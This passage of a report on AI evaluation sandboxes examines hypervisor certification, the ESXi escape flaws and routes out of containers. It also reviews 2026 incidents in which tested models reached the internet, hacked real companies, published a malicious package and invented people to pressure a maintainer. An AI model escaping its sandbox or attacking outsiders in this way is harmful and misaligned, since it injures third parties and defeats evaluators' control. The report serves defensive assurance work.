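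| FPT_HCL_EXT.1, hypercall controls | Check the values a guest passes in a hypercall | Tries an invalid value on each documented hypercall |
| FPT_VDP_EXT.1, virtual device parameters | Check what a guest sends to virtual devices, such as a virtual disk | Tries at least one illegal value on each interface |
| FPT_DVD_EXT.1, disconnected devices | Block access to virtual devices that the guest doesn't have | Removes a device and scans for it from inside the guest |
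| FDP_HBI_EXT.1, hardware-based isolation | Use hardware protections where a guest has direct access to a physical device | Checks the vendor's explanation and instructions |
| FDP_VMS_EXT.1, separation of virtual machines | Block data sharing between guests unless an administrator allows it | Turns each sharing mechanism on and off between pairs of guests |
| FDP_VNC_EXT.1, virtual networking | Show a network's traffic only to guests on that network | Tries to connect a guest as an administrator and as an ordinary user |

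FPT_VIV_EXT.1 is the requirement closest to the isolation claim. According to NIAP's note on it, a product fails if guest software of any privilege level can crash the virtualization system or break out and run code on the platform. The profile has no test for this requirement, and the laboratory only has to confirm that the vendor has described how the product prevents such crashes and breakouts.

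According to VMware's *Workload Security*, this is because isolation is an emergent property of security functions such as access control, and a laboratory can test the functions but not the property directly. VMware is right that no number of failed escape attempts would prove that escape is impossible. But a laboratory could still try to escape, and a single success would prove that the product doesn't isolate its guests.

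The tests of hypercalls and virtual devices include only a little hostile input. One bad value per interface will expose a vendor that forgot to check inputs at all, but probably not a mistake that appears only after an unusual sequence of requests. NIAP also doesn't expect laboratories to read the source code for these tests.

### How hard the laboratory tries to break in

The Common Criteria have a separate stage for looking for vulnerabilities. Laboratories rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The levels run from "Basic" through "Enhanced-Basic" and "Moderate" to "High".

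Under NIAP's profile, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether the product resists an attacker with Basic attack potential. NIAP acknowledges that most vulnerabilities found in such products take more sophistication to exploit than a basic attacker has. It doesn't expect laboratories to test for those until someone has built and distributed standard tools. Until then, laboratories comment on how likely the vulnerabilities are, based on the vendor's documentation. Certification is therefore weak evidence that the product would contain a model with strong cyber capabilities.

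The German evaluation went further. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, chose which parts of ESXi to target based on how exposed each was, how likely it was to contain flaws and how well Broadcom had tested it. The functional tests also covered the virtual processor and hypercalls, both of which a guest can reach. BSI reports that no attack at the Enhanced-Basic level succeeded.

Readers can't learn from BSI's report which attacks the laboratory tried, or whether any nearly succeeded, because the technical report is confidential. The American scheme publishes more about its laboratories' work. *VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e Assurance Activity Report* (Vandersmissen, Sikkema and Barton, 2025) is the test laboratory's account of what it did, and Oracle has published a similar report on a hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization software built into Linux. Developers can read in these reports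 how a laboratory examined the breakout requirement, but the American search for vulnerabilities is shallower than the German one.

### Patches and expiry

A certificate applies to the exact software that the laboratory examined. BSI's certificate covers build 25191479 of ESXi 8.0g, and BSI publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the installation file so that customers can check they have the right one. When Broadcom releases a security patch, customers have to either install it and run software that BSI hasn't certified, or leave a known weakness in place.

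BSI advises customers to use certified updates where they exist. Otherwise, it advises them to ask the vendor to have the update certified, and to decide in the meantime whether to install it anyway or take other precautions. The vendor can extend the certificate to a changed version if a further review finds no security deficiency.

For a sandbox, the patched, uncertified version is usually the better choice. A published flaw greatly reduces the work a model must do to escape, while a patch normally has only a small chance of introducing a new way out. An evaluator that applied METR's three-day deadline for critical patches to its own hypervisor would stop running the certified build after the first critical patch.

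BSI's certificate for ESXi 8.0g is valid until February 2031, but this doesn't mean BSI expects the product to withstand every attack until then. BSI notes that attack methods evolve and suggests a reassessment about once a year for customers who need current results. It reserves the right to revoke the certificate, and the vendor must immediately report any vulnerability it learns about. American certificates can be valid for less time. The one for ESXi 7.0 Update 3d ran from September 2022 to September 2024, according to sec-certs, a website that collects certification data.

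### From a certified hypervisor to a contained model

The conclusion that the model cannot reach the host depends on five premises, and a government's certification of the hypervisor can only partly support them.

*The sandbox runs the certified version.* An evaluator can check this on its own machines. NIAP requires products to report both the running version and the most recently installed version, since an update may not take effect until a restart. Someone renting a virtual machine generally can't get this information from the provider's hypervisor and has to rely on what the provider says.

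The certificate for ESXi 8.0g covers only one configuration, which the laboratory tested on one model of Dell server. Broadcom lists features that customers must not use if they want to stay within that configuration, including SSH (remote command-line access), vSAN (storage shared across servers) and vMotion (which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another). Large clusters often rely on vMotion for maintenance, so many ordinary ESXi installations are probably outside the certificate.

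The list also includes PCI passthrough, which assigns a physical device to a virtual machine. Evaluators commonly use it to provide a graphics processor. METR's hardened runtimes can't provide a graphics processor, and an evaluator that worked around this by attaching one to an ESXi virtual machine would leave the certified configuration.

Even with the right features turned off, administrators have to configure the rest correctly. VMware's *NIAP Common Criteria Guidance Supplement* gives the steps for ESXi 8.0 Update 3e. NIAP and Broadcom assume that administrators are trustworthy and follow the instructions, so the certificate is no evidence that the evaluator's administrators followed them.

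*The certification applies to the hypervisor.* NIAP's profile excludes containers, the software inside guests and the hardware. If a hypervisor runs on top of a general-purpose operating system, the profile excludes that system too, even if the two work closely together. Broadcom also left out vCenter, the server administrators normally use to manage large ESXi installations. Someone who gained control of vCenter could change or copy virtual machines without defeating the hypervisor.

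*The model is no stronger an attacker than the laboratory assumed.* This premise is already doubtful and will become harder to defend. The Common Criteria rates an attack that takes an expert several months as much harder than one that takes a week. If a model can do the same work in a week, an attack that the laboratory reasonably ruled out becomes feasible, even though the hypervisor hasn't changed. An evaluator can also run many attempts in parallel. AISI found that models broke out of containers more often when given more computation. Hypervisors are harder targets, but the same concern applies.

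*No undiscovered flaw lets a guest out.* No certificate can establish this, and in ESXi's case it was false for some time.

### The ESXi flaws of March 2025

On 4 March 2025, Broadcom disclosed three flaws in ESXi and related products that attackers could use to get from a virtual machine to the hypervisor. Rapid7 (2025), a security company, noted that nobody could exploit them remotely, because an attacker first needed privileged access inside a virtual machine. That requirement gives an ordinary company some protection, since an intruder would have to break into its servers first. In an AI evaluation, the model may have that access from the start, because the evaluator gives it a virtual machine to work in, often with full privileges. A model confined to a container inside the virtual machine would first have to take over the virtual machine's kernel.

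The escape had two stages. According to Broadcom's advisory, as reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, the most serious flaw let an administrator of a virtual machine run code on the host, in the process that represents that machine. ESXi runs each of these processes in its own sandbox to protect the host and other guests, but another flaw let code in the process escape the sandbox into the hypervisor's kernel.

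Broadcom had information that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and patching was the only remedy it offered. Microsoft had reported the most serious flaw. Kaspersky's *Three VMware vulnerabilities* notes that neither company named the attacker or a victim. Nearly a year later, Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* reported that criminals were using the flaw in the second stage, so releasing a patch evidently had not ended the danger for everyone.

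The flaws probably affected a version that NIAP had certified. According to an evaluation report on sec-certs, ESXi 7.0 Update 3d was the first product that a laboratory evaluated against version 1.1 of the profile together with its server module. Rapid7's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) lists a required patch for every ESXi 7.0 line up to 7.0.3, which includes Update 3d. If the faulty code was already there in 2022, ESXi had a route from guest to host for the whole two years the certificate was valid.

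NIAP's certificate had expired six months before Broadcom disclosed the flaws, and public records don't show when the faulty code entered the product. The episode doesn't suggest that the laboratory was careless, because it had to look for publicly known weaknesses and test against a basic attacker, and these flaws were secret until someone exploited them. The certificate could accurately describe the evaluation even though the product's isolation could be escaped.

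Later certificates appear to cover repaired versions. InvGate's *VMware ESXi 8.0*, a software vendor's reference page, attributes the fixes to Update 3d of ESXi 8.0, one update before the version that NIAP's June 2025 report covers. BSI's certificate covers an even later release. Neither gives much information about undiscovered flaws.

Planning for a hypervisor failure would help an evaluator even if every premise about the certificate were true. The evaluator could run dangerous tests on physical servers that hold nothing else of value, so that an escaped model would find no other customer's data and no useful credentials. It could also ask how quickly it would learn of a new flaw and whether it could stop all running tests that day.

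### What a mathematical proof would add

Formal verification addresses undiscovered flaws more directly. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code meets it, with software checking each step of the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows for, including those that no one has tested.

The best-known formally verified operating-system kernel is seL4, which is small and can also serve as a hypervisor. Its developers proved that its C code matches its specification and that the specification keeps components apart if their access rights are set correctly. For the verified code, these proofs rule out whole classes of programming error that laboratories find only through luck or persistent testing.

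The proofs depend on assumptions, and an attacker can look for a way out where one of them is false. The processor has to match its mathematical model. Any start-up code and hand-written machine instructions outside the proof have to be correct. Devices that write directly to memory need separate restraints, and the starting configuration has to grant only the intended rights. The main proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

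The value of a proof also depends on which components it covers. In the ESXi case, the more serious flaw gave the attacker control of the process that represents the virtual machine, and the attacker then moved from that process into the hypervisor's kernel. A proof covering only the kernel could have stopped the second stage but would not have stopped the first. Hypervisors also contain a great deal of code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. That code handles input from the guest, so a proof that omits it leaves much of the exposed surface unverified.

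In December 2025, Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a formally verified component that separates virtual machines on servers with its Graviton5 processors. An evaluator that uses AWS can't simply cite it, because a developer would want to know whether the sandboxes run on those servers, which code the proof covers and what assumptions it depends on. The Common Criteria require vendors to supply formal proofs about the design at the highest level, but not at level 4, where BSI certified ESXi.

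### What cloud providers can show

Most evaluators rent virtual machines, so they depend on evidence about a whole platform and the company that runs it. They usually start with the provider's SOC 2 report. That report can cover the controls that separate customers from each other but, as with METR's own SOC 2 report, its value depends on whether the provider promised to isolate virtual machines.

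ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, an organisation has to assess its risks, choose controls and satisfy a certification body that it runs this process properly. ISO/IEC 27017 adds guidance for cloud services, including a control on segregation in virtual environments, under which a provider should protect each customer's virtual environment from other customers and unauthorised people.

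The standard's segregation requirement sounds close to the isolation claim, but it leaves the technical means to the provider. An auditor would typically examine policies, designs and records rather than spend weeks attacking the hypervisor. Two providers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one had a much stronger barrier. The certificate is better evidence that someone at the provider is responsible for segregation and has to review it regularly.

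FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, involves more hands-on testing. Independent assessors examine the provider's controls, and the programme's guidance for penetration testers has included attacks from a customer's account on the provider's management systems and on other customers. A model that had taken over an evaluator's virtual machine would be in much the same position as a tester making those attacks. However, usually only the provider and the agencies see the detailed results, so a model developer may learn only that the provider is authorised.

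Some providers also publish the design of their hypervisors, which lets outsiders see which components handle a guest's requests. Amazon has described the security design of its Nitro System, and NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed Amazon's claims about it in 2023. But the review mainly concerned whether Amazon's own staff could reach customers' data, rather than whether a model could get out of a virtual machine.

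All this evidence is about keeping customers apart. The provider's customer is the evaluator, and the model under test is part of the evaluator's workload. If the model obtains the evaluator's credentials and uses them to read another test's results or start new machines, the separation between customers is still intact. The evaluator is therefore responsible for everything inside its own account, and the provider's certificates do not cover it.

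### A container on managed Kubernetes

Suppose an evaluator uses a managed Kubernetes service, in which a provider runs the control software and the evaluator starts containers on a group of nodes. Each node is a virtual machine on ESXi 8.0g. The provider has followed Broadcom's instructions exactly and does not use vMotion. The model has full privileges inside an ordinary container. The table lists the routes it might take.

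| Route | Does the hypervisor's certificate cover it? |
|---|---|
| From the container into the node's kernel | No, because the container and the node's kernel are both software inside a guest |
| From the container to another sandbox on the same node | No, for the same reason |
| From the container to the Kubernetes control interface, using a stray credential | No. It depends on access rules set by the evaluator and the provider |
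| From the container to the cloud's management interface, through the metadata service | No. It depends on network rules and the permissions attached to the node |
| From the container to the internet | Only in part. The hypervisor keeps virtual networks apart, but administrators decide what each network connects to |
| From a tool that runs outside the sandbox to the internet | No, because the traffic never passes through the sandbox |
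| From the node to the hypervisor | Yes, against attacks up to the strength the laboratory considered |
| From the node to another virtual machine on the same server | Yes, with the same limit |

A model could do a lot of damage by the other routes while every claim in BSI's certificate remained true. If the evaluator had announced that its sandbox ran "on a certified hypervisor", the statement would have been true but would have misled anyone who took it as a description of what the model could reach.

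The certificate becomes relevant once the model controls the node, because the hypervisor is then the barrier between the model and the provider's server. That server may hold other customers' virtual machines, and a breach there would be far harder to contain than one inside the evaluator's account. The provider therefore has good reason to care about the certificate, even if it gives the model's developer little assurance.

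The evidence the developer should ask for depends on the sandbox runtime. gVisor's substitute kernel also runs inside the guest, so the certificate does not cover it. The software that creates Kata's small virtual machines on the node is a different product from ESXi, so the evaluator would need separate evidence for it.

With METR's Nitro runtime, evidence about Amazon's hypervisor would help assess the first boundary around the model. But that boundary also includes the two helper programs on the node, which the model can send data to. NIAP's profile places software installed specifically to provide virtualization inside the evaluation. A certificate or proof that left the helpers out would not cover the whole boundary.

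### Certifying the sandbox itself

An evaluator could avoid many of these gaps by getting its own sandbox boundary certified. But NIAP's virtualization profile excludes containers, so it wouldn't work for an ordinary container sandbox.

The evaluator could instead write its own security target, as Broadcom did. It would name the tested model as the attacker and cover everything that confines the model, including the container runtime, the node, the egress proxy and the program that checks each run's settings. It could also ask for a higher attack level than Enhanced-Basic. A laboratory would then examine the whole path from the model's first command to the outside world, including how the components work together.

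Such a certificate would be hard to keep current because evaluators change their platforms often. METR, for example, replaced its main internal service around the time of its own audit. Each change to the runtime or the proxy would take the sandbox outside the certified version until someone reviewed it. A certificate might therefore suit a small, stable core, such as the sandbox runtime and the proxy, while the evaluator itself tests the parts that change more often.

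A developer told that a product is certified should ask for the certificate number and the security target. BSI publishes a list of certified products, with a report on each product's evaluation. The security target's section on the product's boundary usually shows whether the model's sandbox is inside it, and the list of forbidden features may show that the AI evaluator's setup already departs from the certified configuration.

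## Where isolation failed in the 2026 evaluation incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during cybersecurity tests. The main cases fit three of the four kinds of event described at the start: an opening left by mistake, the exploitation of a connected service, and the misuse of access that the evaluator had granted. Readers can test audit evidence against each case by asking whether a clean SOC 2 report or a certified hypervisor would have given any warning.

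### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, an outside evaluator, tests models' hacking skills for several developers before the models are released. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the test network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag".

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents involving its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs. All three happened in, or in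 contact with, Irregular's environments.

The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until the July review. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany public releases, but they still had their safety training.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's web address matched the fictional target's name. It extracted credentials and got into a database of real customer or business records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the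 sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. In its September update, Anthropic raised its count to four incidents in seven runs and corrected the date of the earliest known case from April to January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity.

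In this report's terms, the configuration failed. Continuity also failed, since the first known incident went unnoticed for about six months. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person or program monitoring it live would have had time to intervene. The affected organisations didn't raise the alarm either. Anthropic had reached two of the first three by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

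Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with its partner. An auditor would need a different check to detect each. If Irregular's design called for no internet access and an engineer left the connection on, comparing the settings with the design would expose the error. If the design allowed internet access but Anthropic wrote in its prompt that there was none, that comparison would find no discrepancy. The auditor would have to compare Irregular's design with what Anthropic believed it had ordered.

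Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since given an explanation closer to the first. In November, Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quoted him as saying that the "isolation guards" were not set up as intended for the specific tests. He blamed human error and time pressure, but also called it a misunderstanding. Bloomberg notes he has disclosed few technical details.

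### The other developers

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a related incident. A model had exploited a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. OpenAI (2026) stresses that the incident involved no sophisticated escape or previously unknown flaw.

Meta confirmed a case in early August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's model, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests. Martin then asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected, and a spokesperson declined to say (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026).

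In at least one more case, Gemini entered the systems of three real companies in May, which Google confirmed on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed its way past a login in one run and used exposed credentials from public repositories in two others. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google hadn't thought the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they caused the companies no harm.

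Google also said that it didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic's later work gives some reason for caution about that reasoning. In July, Anthropic had presented its research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. When it reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, and Anthropic now thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time. Evaluators can't count on a model not to use a connection they leave open.

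### Irregular's account and its critics

In August, Irregular published its own findings in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The paper attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, and argues that they are "not materially separate incidents". The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular chose a company name it believed was fictional, but its background check missed a real domain with the same name. The instructions gave the model internal addresses for the target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation.

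Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the incidents. It runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular says ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously, so a tool that flags every attack will also flag the legitimate ones.

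Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, sharply criticized the account, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He noted that Irregular gives three explanations for the name overlap: a human oversight, an obscure domain that its check failed to find, and new domains that may appear after a test is designed. Irregular's proposal to recheck names continuously would address only the last. Woodward also objected that the post gives no dates, names no one responsible for the fixes and sets no criteria for judging them, so outside readers have no claims they could show to be false.

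Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, found it odd that Irregular presented monitoring as an unsolved problem, since watching models in such tests is essentially its job. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures".

Most of this criticism seems fair. However, The Record wrote that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the affected third parties, and the current version of Irregular's post says that it ensured they were notified.

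The claim of a single scenario also appears to conflict with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one of them depended on the shared company name. The two accounts are compatible if Irregular means that one network setting was wrong across several scenarios. The shared name would then be a side issue, because it explains why some models attacked one particular company but not why they could reach the internet. A fault shared by several scenarios would also affect more runs than a fault in one.

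After Google's disclosure, Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four developers separately losing control of their models would be a problem of capability, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem of supplier management. This is right about the count, because four announcements about the same evaluator aren't four independent pieces of evidence that sandboxes fail. But Irregular's customers needed to know about the fault whether or not it counted as one incident, and the public learned of it over seven weeks. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not made any when the post appeared.

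The figure of 1 in 10,000 counts only simulations in which a model took offensive action against a real system, not all those in which it could have. If a thousand runs had an open connection and the model attacked an outsider in one of them, the isolation claim was false in all thousand. A developer would need the number of runs with an open connection to judge how well Irregular isolated its sandboxes, but neither Irregular's post nor Anthropic's July report gives it.

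Irregular also says in its post that it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Woodward thought this was probably true as intended but potentially misleading, because the customers are the AI developers and the victims were other companies. Typical SOC 2 commitments, such as the six in METR's report, also concern customers' information. A conventional audit might therefore have helped little, since Irregular could have kept all of these commitments throughout the months in which models were attacking other companies from its machines.

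### Access that AISI granted on purpose

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately enabled internet access. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and wanted the models to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

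Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

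The virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and AISI says no agent tried to break out. None of the five parts of the isolation claim failed, but the permission was far too broad. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the open internet.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left there. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's model had left in public view. Even if a hypervisor separates two virtual machines perfectly, it can't prevent such influence when both machines can read the same website.

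AISI caught the activity when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. SOC 2 audits commonly examine this kind of general monitoring. It worked better than anything in place at Irregular, but it didn't raise the alert until the fourth day. AISI considers the lack of evaluation-specific monitoring one of the causes. It also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

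Some of the prompts also contained mistakes, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI thinks a task that seems impossible may make a model more likely to break the rules, but notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

### OpenAI, Hugging Face and an unknown flaw

Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) traces the best-known case to an internal OpenAI evaluation of advanced cyber capabilities, which did not involve an outside evaluator. The sandbox was supposed to have no open route to the internet, but it could use a service that supplied software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and went on to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description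 of "tens of thousands of automated actions".

Isolation failed here at the connected services. The models used a connection that the design allowed, so checking the network settings against the design would have found no problem. The design relied on the package service being secure. This makes the case the most troubling one for an evaluator that does its routine work well. Irregular's problem had a simple fix, which Lahav says took less than a day, but there is no equally simple fix for unknown flaws in services that a sandbox needs.

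Anthropic checked its own recent internal evaluations for similar incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) reports that automated monitors found no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The monitors did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

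This is modest evidence that configuration mistakes are more common than broken boundaries, at least at one developer. The result covers only recent evaluations that used Anthropic's sandbox tooling, and Anthropic examined its own transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

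### Would an audit or a certificate have helped?

The table applies the evidence from the last two chapters to each case. Its answers are this report's analysis, not an auditor's findings. They assume typical SOC 2 controls like those METR lists, such as annual firewall reviews, approval of software changes and vulnerability scans. Irregular's post doesn't mention which outside audits, if any, the company had undergone.

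| Case | What failed | Would a typical SOC 2 control have covered it? | Would a hypervisor certificate have covered it? | What would have revealed it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | Configuration: the internet connection was open | Probably not. Firewall and change controls may not reach the settings of a single test | No. Administrators decide what a virtual network connects to | Trying to connect out from the sandbox before the first run |
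| AISI, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI | No part of the isolation claim. Models misused access that AISI had granted | Not the permission itself, though ordinary monitoring detected the misuse | No. The virtual machines held | A review of what the access was for, and closely watched trial runs with the same models |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Connected services: the package service had an unknown flaw | Only in part. Scans and patches deal with known flaws | No. The package service is a separate product | Possibly a strong attack on the service from inside the sandbox |
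| Anthropic's internal sandboxes | Configuration, with no known compromise outside the sandbox | Only if change controls included sandbox settings | No | Comparing the running settings with the design |

The first row is the clearest case. Someone at Irregular or Anthropic could have started the environment, tried to reach an outside address from inside it and seen the connection succeed, which takes minutes and requires no knowledge of hypervisors. An annual firewall review is a poor substitute for this test when a round of evaluations takes two or three days, because an engineer can open a connection for one round and close it long before the next review. Supplier reviews, which SOC 2 also covers, wouldn't necessarily do better, because a developer can meet such a control by reading its evaluator's audit report once a year.

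A SOC 2 report with a control on each run's settings, like the one drafted in the chapter on SOC 2, might have caught Irregular's mistake. But evaluators have had little reason to include such a control, because customers mainly asked about the confidentiality of their models.

The entries in the last column are less certain in the lower rows. A trial at AISI could easily have found no breach, because Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in about four-fifths of its runs. Testers attacking OpenAI's package service might also have missed the flaw, especially if they were less capable than the models or had less time. They could more easily have established how much a model would gain by taking over the service, since they wouldn't have needed to find the flaw first.

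The hypervisor column contains four noes because the failure that the certificate addresses didn't occur in these cases. This doesn't make hypervisors unimportant, since AISI's virtual machines may have prevented a worse outcome and a weaker barrier might have led to another incident.

### How far the public cases can be generalised

This evidence comes from a handful of incidents that became public. Evaluators run enormous numbers of tests, and nobody announces it when a sandbox holds, so the known cases might exaggerate the danger. They might equally understate it, because an incident becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to disclose it.

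The timeline supports the second worry. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed a case. Irregular wouldn't say in August whether other clients were affected, and Google's three companies became known in September. According to Engadget, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had hacked RubyGems, a packaging service for the Ruby programming language, in May, before they got into Hugging Face.

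Anthropic's review is better evidence than a collection of news stories because it gives the total number of runs reviewed. Six of the 141,006 runs involved incidents, or about one in 23,500. METR adds a smaller piece of evidence, an initial scan of its own evaluations that found no agents hacking third parties. These searches suggest that serious attacks on third parties were rare in ordinary testing, even with safeguards reduced.

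These incidents don't establish how often boundaries fail. If a model never tries to reach the internet, its transcript won't show that the connection was open. The rate of attacks also depends heavily on the model and the task, as the gap between Anthropic's figure and AISI's nine runs out of 43 shows. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models were willing roughly 30% of the time. A low rate in last winter's tests is therefore a weak guide to next winter's. Even a record with no incidents has limits, which the next chapter discusses.

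The sceptic is right that these cases don't show how common each kind of isolation failure is. They don't establish that most failures are configuration mistakes, or that hypervisor escapes almost never happen. But one documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can occur and that a given certificate doesn't address it. The answers in the table would be the same if Irregular's connection had been the only one ever left open.

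An independent investigation could fill in some of the missing numbers. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an extendable eight-week review of its four incidents. AISI has said that it also intends to work with METR on a review. METR's president described the incidents to the US Senate at the end of September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), but that testimony was separate from the promised investigation.

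METR published a report on 5 November about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the probe into the hacking incidents. The findings of that probe do not appear to have come out by then. Anthropic says METR will have wide access to its transcripts and can speak to its employees about confidential matters. Anthropic doesn't mention access to Irregular's configuration records, which would be the best evidence of when the connection opened and how many runs had it.

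## What a boundary test with no finding shows

If a tester had tried to reach the internet from inside Irregular's sandbox, the attempt would have succeeded and proved the isolation claim false. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The sandbox may be secure, or the tester may have tried the wrong route, lacked the skill to find the right one, or run out of time. Evaluators that test their sandbox boundaries will mostly report failed attempts, so developers need to know how strongly these support a claim of isolation.

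### Inspections, human testers and the model itself

Configuration inspection is one of three main ways an evaluator can test a boundary. A reviewer picks a sample of runs and compares their settings with the design, much as an auditor would in a Type 2 examination. The reviewer may find an open connection or a missing sandbox runtime, but not an unknown flaw in correctly configured software.

In a penetration test of the boundary, testers start inside the sandbox with the model's privileges and try to get out. They might first try to connect to a few outside addresses, then attack the kernel, the egress proxy or the package mirror.

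In a supervised attempt, the evaluator tells the model to try to escape the sandbox while people watch and can stop it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to do this before they run its models. The test uses the same model that the sandbox is claimed to isolate, although the model may behave differently in a real run.

If the outside address is down, a connection attempt from inside the sandbox fails whether or not the sandbox blocks it. The tester should therefore make the same attempt from a machine with internet access and confirm that it succeeds.

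### An audit rule that requires an attack

Companies that handle payment-card data often separate the systems holding it from the rest of their network, which the industry calls segmentation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, already requires companies that do this to run penetration tests on the separation at least once every 12 months and after any change to it.

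Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, have to test more often, at least once every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025). They could test once a year until the stricter rule became mandatory in February 2018. The council reasons that service providers have larger networks that change more often, so their segmentation is more likely to fail. It recommends testing as often as possible. The same reasoning applies to outside evaluators, which often rebuild their test environments.

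The tests must cover every segmentation method in use. An employee may run them if that person is organisationally independent. The company must fix any exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to verify the fixes. An assessor then reads the latest results and interviews staff. Under SOC 2, by contrast, management could choose controls that never involve attacking the boundary.

PCI DSS also requires testers to attack the boundary between customers of a shared platform. WithPCI, an unofficial online copy of the standard, gives the interval as six months. This requirement is more demanding than those for the cloud certificates discussed earlier, which an auditor can grant based mainly on policies and records.

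The rule transfers fairly well to a sandbox, with the sandbox in place of the untrusted network and the host in place of the card systems. The council explains that many attackers have reached card systems from a network the company believed was isolated. It suggests scanning for machines and services that the untrusted network shouldn't be able to reach.

However, the segmentation rule covers only access to the card systems. A sandbox with an open internet connection could pass an equivalent test if it had no route to the host, so an evaluator would also have to test outbound traffic. These tests should cover more than web connections. Many sandboxes permit DNS lookups, and the council warns elsewhere in the standard that malicious software can hide its messages in them.

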